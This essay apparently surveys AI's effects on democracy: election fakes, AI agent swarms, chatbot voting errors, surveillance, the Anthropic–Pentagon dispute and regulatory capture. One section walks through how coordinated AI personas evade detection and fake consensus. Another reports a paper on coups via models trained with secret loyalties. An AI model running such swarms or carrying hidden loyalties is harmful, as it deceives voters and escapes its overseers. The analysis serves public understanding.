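Other fakes work only if people believe them. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how somebody posted an AI-made image of Utah election results in 2025 before the polls had closed. The lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters not to be fooled. An image like this could discourage people from voting, or make the real results look fraudulent if they differ. It needs no advertising budget, and the Wesleyan count would not include it.

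### How an AI swarm would work

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI agents that hold different conversations in pursuit of the same goal. In older networks of fake accounts, many accounts repeated one script. Unlike an advertisement, an AI swarm would hide the fact that anybody was campaigning.

Suppose an operator wants people in one region to doubt the vote count. The system first gives each agent a name, a biography and a memory of its past posts, so that it can spend months posting about football or school meals before it mentions the election. It then works out which online communities matter and places agents in them.

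When the time comes, the agents divide the work. One complains that her polling station ran out of ballots. Another, in a different group, claims to have heard something similar. A third pretends to be skeptical, then convinced. They write in different styles and at different hours, so software that looks for suspiciously similar accounts may miss them. Meanwhile, the system tests many versions of the story, and the agents switch to the one that gets the strongest response.

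Other members of these groups see strangers who seem to agree, which is normally good evidence. If each independent report of a ballot shortage raises a reader's odds of believing in it by half, five reports multiply the odds by about 7.6. If one operator wrote all five, they deserve no more weight than a single report, but the reader can't tell. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about the "wisdom of crowds," which depends on people judging independently. The false consensus could therefore mislead readers even if no single post is very persuasive.

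Adaptation is probably the weakest step. A swarm can measure likes and replies, but not votes. Replies may predict votes as poorly as opinions predicted signatures in the petition experiments, so a swarm that adapts to replies may get better at starting arguments without getting better at changing votes.

### Documented operations and forecasts

Swarms like this are still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from the simpler cases of people using AI to produce content and centrally managed networks of fake personas.

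Influence campaigns already use AI to write articles and run fake accounts. One state-backed campaign published more articles after its operators adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and also decided whether an account should like, share or ignore a post, which comes closer to a swarm than writing text alone. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

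In a 2026 paper, Schroeder and colleagues analyze the risks of swarms, mainly in Mali and Ethiopia, but do not measure any swarms. They expect the first operations to combine people, who supply local knowledge, language skills and trusted accounts, with AI, which supplies volume and translation. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, so a swarm could reach only a minority directly.

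But that minority includes journalists, officials and religious leaders, who pass on what they read online through radio and word of mouth. People who hear a fake account's story on the radio have no clues about where it came from, and an online correction may never reach them. The two countries also differ in who would be likely to run a swarm. In Mali, domestic and foreign groups already compete for influence in a fragmented media landscape. In Ethiopia, the state has organized online influence campaigns to support its own account of events.

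### The case against panic

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators badly overestimated what AI would do to elections. They concluded that AI mattered far less in the elections of 2023 and 2024 than familiar problems such as politicians' willingness to lie, although some had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon."

Simon and Altay argue mostly that persuading large numbers of people is hard, whatever the technology. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising during the 2024 US presidential election, yet an earlier analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in US general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another study removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the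 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on feelings about the candidates. Simon and Altay add that people have far more to read and watch than they have time for, that personalized messages help campaigns little, and that party loyalty and social background shape votes much more than any video.

Part of this argument is out of date, because campaigns barely used AI in their advertisements in 2024 but used it a lot in 2026. The central claim has held up better, because nobody has traced an election result to AI since then either. The chatbot experiments weaken the part about changing minds, so the difficulty of reaching people is now the stronger part of the argument.

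Skeptics and the researchers who warn about AI swarms disagree most about what limits influence operations. Both sides can point to the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. In their 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues blame human labor, blunt messages and slow improvement, all of which AI would fix. But if the limit was the audience, a thousand times as many accounts would mostly reach the same 1 percent. A swarm might get around this by joining communities instead of waiting for followers. When investigators uncover the next operation, they could help settle the question by publishing how many users saw its content and how much each of them saw.

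The reassuring evidence also covers a limited range of cases. The 40 field experiments concern general elections, in which most voters can go by party. Voters can't do that in a primary like Massie's, and in local races they may know almost nothing about the candidates. AI is cheap enough for local groups to use. In February 2026, for instance, the Republican committee of Loudoun County in Virginia released three AI-made advertisements attacking the state's governor. Simon and Altay also restrict their argument to broadly democratic countries, which leaves out places like Mali, and use the narrow definition of democracy, which leaves out damage to public debate.

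The reaction to an influence campaign can also do damage. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 over alleged online manipulation, so the country had to rerun the election even if the manipulation had persuaded few voters.

### Harms that vote totals miss

When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched video of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. This false denial won back more support than silence or an apology among people who had read about the scandal, but it generally didn't help among those who had watched the video.

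But the researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a good deepfake. Video evidence may now be easier to dismiss as fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made. Such false claims become a little easier to believe each time a campaign does use AI to fake a crowd. In the 2026 Texas primary, the Democrat Jasmine Crockett ran an advertisement that used AI to enlarge hers, the Washington Examiner reports.

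The experts Walker interviewed expect a more general loss of trust, in which people start to assume that real material is fake. Suppose 2 of every 100 political videos someone sees are fake. If they become suspicious and reject a fifth of all videos without getting better at spotting fakes, then out of every 100 videos they will on average avoid less than one fake and reject almost 20 genuine ones. Warnings about AI can also have this effect, and Simon and Altay worry that alarmed commentary could reduce trust in democracy. Advice on how to check a particular video should do less harm than telling people to doubt everything.

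Fakes also hurt the people in them. During the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake advertisement that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani, then deleted it. Mamdani won, so the election result does not show this harm. Much of the abuse is sexual and aimed at women. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which researches disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Such abuse may deter some people from running for office, which vote counts would not show. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms could produce it on a scale that looks like spontaneous public anger. Candidates also have to spend time answering milder fakes instead of talking about their own plans.

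Chatbots can mislead voters without anybody intending it. In early 2024 a group of journalists and researchers called the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate five leading models' answers to voters' questions. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. One model explained how to vote by text message in California, which isn't possible. That summer Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for getting onto the presidential ballot had passed in nine states. After five states' election chiefs complained, xAI changed Grok to direct people to an official website.

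Those models are long out of date, and today's make fewer mistakes of this kind. But voting rules are unusually hard to get right because they vary from place to place and sometimes change shortly before an election. Chatbots can also give bad voting advice even when their facts are right. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting guides and found that in 56 percent of cases they ranked one of the same two parties first, whatever views the user had described.

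A chatbot's wrong answer in a private conversation is harder to correct than a public deepfake, because election officials never see it. If 2 million people asked a chatbot how to vote, 2 percent got a wrong answer and a tenth of those failed to vote as a result, 4,000 votes would be lost. That would rarely change who won, and most of the 4,000 people wouldn't know that anyone else had received the same answer.

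## How does AI strengthen rulers against citizens and officials?

AI can strengthen a government in two ways. It makes it easier to turn collected data into action against individuals, and it can replace soldiers, police officers and clerks who might refuse an order. There is fairly good evidence from China that AI surveillance reduces unrest. The replacement of people who might refuse is still mostly a forecast, because no state yet relies on AI for most of its policing or fighting.

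### The cost of reading everything

Surveillance used to need a lot of staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and even more informants. Phones and cameras have since made it much cheaper to collect information, but until recently people still had to review it.

Suppose a security agency holds a million private messages and wants to find the people organizing a protest. An analyst takes 30 seconds to read a message and record a judgment, works 1,600 hours a year, and costs $50 an hour. A language model takes in 400 tokens (word fragments) per message, including its instructions, and writes 50 in reply. The agency pays $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and can process 100 messages a second.

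Suppose also that 100 of the messages come from organizers. The model catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 messages. An analyst needs five minutes to check each flagged message. All these numbers are assumptions, and the comparison favors the human analysts because it assumes that nobody has to check their work.

| Method | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
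| Analysts read every message | 8,300 hours, or about five analysts for a year | $417,000 |
| Model processes every message, nobody checks | Under 3 hours of computing | $300 |
| Model processes every message, analysts check what it flags | 840 analyst hours | $42,300 |

The model is about 1,400 times cheaper than the analysts if nobody checks the messages it flags, but only about ten times cheaper if somebody does, because more than 99 percent of those messages are false alarms and clearing innocent people takes time. The technology therefore saves the most money for governments that don't mind punishing the wrong people, since they can skip the checks. A more accurate model would narrow this gap. If it wrongly flagged only 1 message in 10,000, the whole job would cost about $1,100, including the checks.

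The agency still has to obtain the messages, match them to names and punish the people it finds. Prison remains expensive, but a government can also cancel a visa, open a tax audit or hold up a license. These penalties are mostly paperwork, which an AI agent could prepare. Cheap surveillance may therefore lead to many punishments, each too minor to attract much attention.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

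It is hard to test whether such tools help rulers, because governments tend to buy them where they already expect trouble. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, partly got around this problem for facial recognition in China. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local public security agencies, mainly the police, bought from AI companies.

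When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, agencies there bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. The researchers used the weather to check whether unrest was causing the purchases. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local thunder or rain affected whether it also broke out in the prefecture, and a thunderstorm shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

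The team also used the weather to study what happened after the police bought the technology. Weather that usually goes with unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI. Where the police had also bought cameras, the effect fell by at least half, though cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools also made no detectable difference, which makes it less likely that the prefectures buying more technology were simply calmer.

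The size of the effect is uncertain, as the published margin of error on the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to about half. Purchases weren't random, even though the weather effectively was, so some unmeasured difference between heavy and light buyers could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

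Repression also helped the AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest released about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and were more likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its citizens may therefore improve those tools and make them easier for other governments to get.

Some of this may not apply to democracies. Cameras that identify protesters deter them mainly because they expect punishment, so the same cameras may deter far fewer people where courts protect the right to protest. An elected mayor who buys facial recognition after a demonstration could also lose votes for it, a risk Chinese officials don't face. The study also predates the wide use of language models, which, unlike facial recognition, can help governments work out what millions of people think before any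 of them protests.

### Does surveillance deter speech and protest?

Some of the best-known evidence on whether surveillance deters people in a democracy comes from Wikipedia traffic. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of US government surveillance. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend turned downward. Reading these articles was legal, so people seem to have avoided even innocent behavior that might look suspicious. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and looking up fewer articles is much less serious than giving up politics.

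Protesters often know about surveillance and go out anyway. In Hong Kong in 2019, huge crowds marched despite fears of facial recognition. Many protesters wore masks, and some pulled down "smart" lampposts that they suspected were being used to spy on them. Anger at surveillance can also become a reason to protest. Surveillance probably deters people most when they have a lot to lose and little legal protection, and when a movement is still too small for its members to feel safe in a crowd.

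In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, an effort officials called "Catch and Revoke." Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the wider policy of revoking visas by arguing that nobody has a right to a visa and that the country needn't admit people who support terrorists.

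University teachers' associations sued. At the trial that July, a Homeland Security official testified that his office had reassigned analysts to review more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote 100 to 200 reports. Two noncitizen professors said they had cut back their travel, writing or political activity after seeing others arrested. The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions, but in September Judge William Young ruled that the policy existed and violated the First Amendment.

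The trial is good evidence that fear of deportation silenced some people, but weak evidence about AI, since people did most of the work it revealed. It does show how much the effort was limited by staff time. If a language model had gone through the names, the office could have started with every student visa holder in the country instead of a list someone else had compiled.

### AI in US immigration enforcement

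In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that uses data to choose whom to deport, follow their cases and track who leaves the country voluntarily. ICE said it would prioritize violent criminals, gang members and people who had overstayed visas. Critics fear that a system combining records from many agencies could be used against anyone. Palantir denies that it is building a master database of Americans, and says its customers control their own data and decide how to use the software.

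ICE agents also carry Mobile Fortify, an app that the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches about 200 million images to find the person's name and immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that the agency could trust a match over a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security defends the app as a lawful way to verify identity. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the department, alleging among other things that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

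If agents do treat a match as conclusive, they skip the expensive step in the table above. A person stopped because of a false match then has to prove who they are to an agent who already believes the match. American citizens run this risk too, because an agent can't tell by looking who is a citizen.

### The people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and this has sometimes saved democracies. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he hadn't done it. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

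Clerks can be as important a check on rulers as soldiers. A government that wants to purge a voter roll or audit its critics needs people to draw up lists, send letters and enter records, and any of them might stall, resign or call a journalist. Suppose an illegal scheme needs 100 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is over 99 percent. If AI agents allow five officials to run the scheme, that chance falls to 23 percent. Real officials influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the protection a large staff provides, but a scheme with fewer participants is still easier to keep secret.

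There is a small sign of this change in China, where Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that police forces treat AI partly as a replacement for staff. It doesn't mean the police could no longer refuse orders, because the departments were still hiring, and an analyst who sees the surveillance data may be better placed to leak it than a patrol officer.

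Developers also train AI models to refuse some harmful requests. A model that reliably rejected illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened official, since every copy would refuse. But one decision about training could remove the refusal from every copy, while a ruler who faces thousands of reluctant people has to persuade or replace many of them separately.

### AI-enabled coups

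Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. They describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems openly loyal to that person rather than to the law or the institution. Somebody with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that would persist when other organizations, including the military, adopted the model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

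The argument holds only if AI becomes capable enough, and controls enough of a state's force and administration, that its controllers need very few human allies. If a coup still needs thousands of soldiers, AI changes little. An army would first have to buy large numbers of autonomous weapons, put them under a single command and leave out the safeguards. Many people would see this happening while they could still object. Rival agencies, states and companies would also have AI, so the plotters would need a large and lasting lead.

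Davidson and colleagues can reply that the handover might look like ordinary modernization. Each step could have a good military reason, especially if a rival country was doing the same, and nobody would have to announce that human soldiers had lost their veto. They also expect that AI could speed up AI research enough to open a wide gap quickly, which is the most speculative part of their case.

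A sudden military takeover therefore seems less likely in the near future than a version of what Orbán did in Hungary, with AI agents helping an elected leader get around uncooperative officials. This kind of executive aggrandizement relies on lawyers, clerks and investigators more than robots, and AI can already do some of their work. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers audit models for secret loyalties, governments require official AI systems to follow the law, and militaries avoid giving any one person control over large numbers of AI systems. These safeguards would help in either case.

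### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. States have treated citizens reasonably well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does most of the work, governments could raise most of their money by taxing AI companies, and citizens would lose their bargaining power even if elections continued. Citizens would find this harder to resist because they would also be losing their wages and their role in public debate. Competition would push each company and country to keep replacing people with AI, even if most of those involved disliked the result.

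The arguments in this section assume that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test, since their governments also depend less on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for natural resources to promote dictatorship. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote.

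These cases show that laws and elections can protect people whose labor the state doesn't need. They are less reassuring about a country that needs hardly anyone's labor, because Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. China also provides some evidence for the premise. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Once officials could identify their opponents, they seem to have had less reason to keep everyone else content.

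The argument is much weaker as a prediction that disempowerment will happen by default. Voters who still control the government could tax AI companies, reserve some decisions for people or slow the replacement of people by AI. AI advisers might also help voters see the danger in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt voters would act early enough, but no existing case can settle whether they would.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

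If officials lose the power to refuse, the companies that supply the AI may be the next ones able to do so. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Using AI for surveillance would make it cheaper to watch citizens, and using it for autonomous warfare could remove soldiers who might disobey.

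Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department had always ruled out two uses. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

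Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the refusal as a narrow exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that he wanted AI to help defend democracies and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He had argued in emails to the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

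The government held that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) defended the department. He argued that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

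US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Searching such data with AI might be lawful and still be what most people would call mass surveillance. In that case, "all lawful uses" permits a good deal that Anthropic's wording would have ruled out. If mass surveillance is already illegal, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited the department, and the argument was mainly about who decides.

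On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have disagreed about the designations. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Anthropic had no way to access the system once the Pentagon was running it.

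In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin thought unpredictability couldn't justify singling out one company, because all such models are unpredictable.

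On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The company says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in lost business, enough to make other suppliers hesitate to refuse the Pentagon even if Anthropic eventually wins.

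A supplier's refusal is also weaker than a soldier's. A soldier knows the order, but Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and its limits existed only in a contract that it had no technical means to enforce. The company is unelected, and another supplier might use the same kind of veto to block something voters want. One company also can't stop a determined government for long. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised these concerns.

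## How do narrow interests capture AI policy?

AI companies have strong reasons to influence public policy and many ways to do it. Their influence counts as capture only if it changes a law and the public loses out as a result. Researchers have documented the companies' efforts fairly well, but have rarely shown either of these effects.

### Small groups with a lot at stake

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one that has more to gain overall. Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost ten firms a total of $2 billion and benefit 200 million adults by a total of $4 billion. Each firm would have $200 million at stake, but each adult would have only $20.

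If lobbying could cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, it would be worth up to $20 million to a single firm. The same 10 points are worth $2 to each adult, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read about the proposal. In theory, the adults could each give 25 cents and raise $50 million for their own campaign. But each would benefit from the rule whether or not they gave, so most would leave it to others. The firms are also tempted to let somebody else pay, but ten firms can easily see who isn't contributing, and they probably already have a trade association.

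In 1971, George Stigler, another economist, made the related argument that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them. For example, established firms may welcome a licensing rule that costs them money if it keeps out competitors who can't afford a license. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies both arguments to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to have a large say in the rules that should restrain them. He would rather rely on long-standing general law about fraud, contracts and injuries than have legislatures write new rules for each technology.

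Olson's argument predicts which groups will make an effort, but those groups do not always win. The United States regulates food, medicines, banks and air pollution, even though these rules impose costs on well-organized industries. A scandal can make millions of people care about an obscure rule, and politicians can win votes by taking up their cause.

AI companies also face organized opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. A law requiring a human lawyer to approve every AI-written contract might protect clients or lawyers' incomes. Narrow interests could therefore make AI policy too strict as well as too lax.

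The amounts at stake could become far larger than in the example. US employers pay more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If AI agents did enough US work for these five companies to collect a sixth of the wage bill, their revenue would roughly double. This comparison is rough because it sets American wages against worldwide revenue, and competition might force AI companies to charge much less than the wages they replace. But a company that expects even a small part of this money can justify spending a lot to influence the rules that affect how much it keeps. The workers would also have far more than $20 each at stake, which gives them a better reason to organize than the adults in the example had.

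### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a strict definition, under which an industry captures regulation when it deliberately acts to turn the rules, or how officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Other interests, such as labor unions, can capture regulation too.

To show capture, a researcher must first state what the public interest is in the particular case, clearly enough that the claim could be proved wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the researcher needs evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

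Suppose the legislature drops the rule in the example after the ten firms lobby against it. The estimate that the rule would bring $4 billion in benefits for $2 billion in costs is a claim about the public interest that critics can check. By that estimate, dropping the rule went against the public interest, and the firms clearly wanted it dropped. But if the legislature dropped it because a court had just struck down a similar rule, the firms did not capture the policy, even though they got the result they wanted.

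A rule that matches what a firm wants is weak evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll warned that researchers who look for winners from a regulation will find some, because almost every regulation makes somebody better off. Firms and the public also sometimes want the same thing. An AI developer might support strict security rules because the theft of its models would hurt both the company and the public.

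Carpenter and Moss use an 1892 letter to show how easily people accept weak evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to adopt the railroads' point of view over time. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted, yet scholars have repeatedly quoted it as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss think the best-supported American case of capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until the government abolished it, but they find gaps even in the evidence that the airlines caused the board's policy.

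The hardest part of identifying capture is usually defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the legislature's laws, so an agency's drift from its statute under industry pressure is a sign of capture. This works reasonably well for agencies, but much of the fight over AI is about what the statutes should say. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts in early 2024 what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

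Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it strong if the regulation does more harm than good, and weak if the regulation still helps the public, though less than it could. Suppose the ten firms got the rule weakened so that it cost $1 billion and brought benefits of $1.5 billion. The net gain to society would fall from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, but abolishing the rule would lose the remaining $0.5 billion too.

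The same distinction weakens Dickinson's case for writing fewer rules, because weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than do without one. Capture can also lead to a decision not to regulate. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would lead to weak AI regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was a real concern at the time. Dickinson can reply that courts still apply the general law when legislatures do nothing, but this helps only with harms that law already covers.

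### How companies exert influence

Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, begins before anyone has drafted a rule and affects which problems officials notice and which solutions they take seriously. The experts described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to beat China, or presenting safety and innovation as opposites. One expert thought attention to AI-made text and images let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety commitments would become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

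News coverage may help companies set the agenda. An analysis of the *New York Times*' reporting on AI found that 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Still, agenda-setting is hard to distinguish from ordinary argument. Regulation does sometimes hold back useful technology, and an official persuaded by a company's good argument hasn't been captured.

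Some lobbying on AI is visible. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of the 2023 total. Lobbyists seek private meetings, hold dinners and run briefings, and some companies and investors donate to political campaigns. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations help the largest firms in particular, because these firms often have the most control over an association's position, which can then look like an industry consensus.

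Companies also hire people who know how government works. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though it might have got two seats anyway. The revolving door between government and industry gives companies useful contacts, and it may make officials more lenient toward firms that could later hire them. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Governments need people who understand AI, and most places to learn about it are companies.

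Some companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer said technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could mean that the staff favor the industry, or that they can tell which proposals wouldn't work.

Funding research is a slower way to influence policy. Universities often can't afford the computing power needed to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies, and this affects which questions they study. A company can also fund professorships, centers and advisory boards for people who already share its views, without paying anyone to change their mind. These researchers may all be honest, but officials will still hear the company's views more often than they otherwise would. Carpenter warns that universities are imperfect judges of capture because they have their own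 interests and rely on both corporate and government money.

In information capture, narrow interests influence policy by controlling the evidence and expertise that officials rely on. A company can withhold information, as OpenAI did when it published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. It can also publish only its best examples. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for a different tactic, in which well-resourced groups submit more technical material than officials and other participants can handle. Nine of the interviews mentioned withholding or selective release, while only one mentioned overload.

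Finally, governments depend on the companies they regulate. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments use big technology companies' infrastructure and count on AI for economic growth. A ministry that runs on one company's cloud service may hesitate to fine that company. If the ministry also replaces civil servants with the company's AI, it may lose the people who could check what the company tells it. But a supplier has much less power when the government can switch to another, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

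### Three studies and what they measure

The three main studies of these channels use different kinds of evidence. Wei and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely, including current and former congressional staff. They know about meetings that leave no public record. Most of them didn't think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

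The interviews can't show how common each channel is. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews, which is evidence that they consider it important but not that it worked in 15 cases. The interviews also took place almost three years ago, when hardly any law on general-purpose AI was in force.

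Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include lobbying, the revolving door, hyping technology, playing the victim and disregarding existing laws. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 percent of articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15 percent). Governments often used the industry's framing too, most frequently when discussing competitiveness.

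The total does not mean that 249 policies were captured. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it, although policy changes in practice if the government then tolerates the violation. An official who says that Europe must be competitive may believe it for good reasons. The researchers make no claim about causes, and one of them repeats this caution in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

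The choice of articles strongly affected the results. The researchers took 25 articles from a collection they had assembled on capture. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The team kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "Musk," "antitrust" or "rule," which probably favored stories about conflicts between companies and the law.

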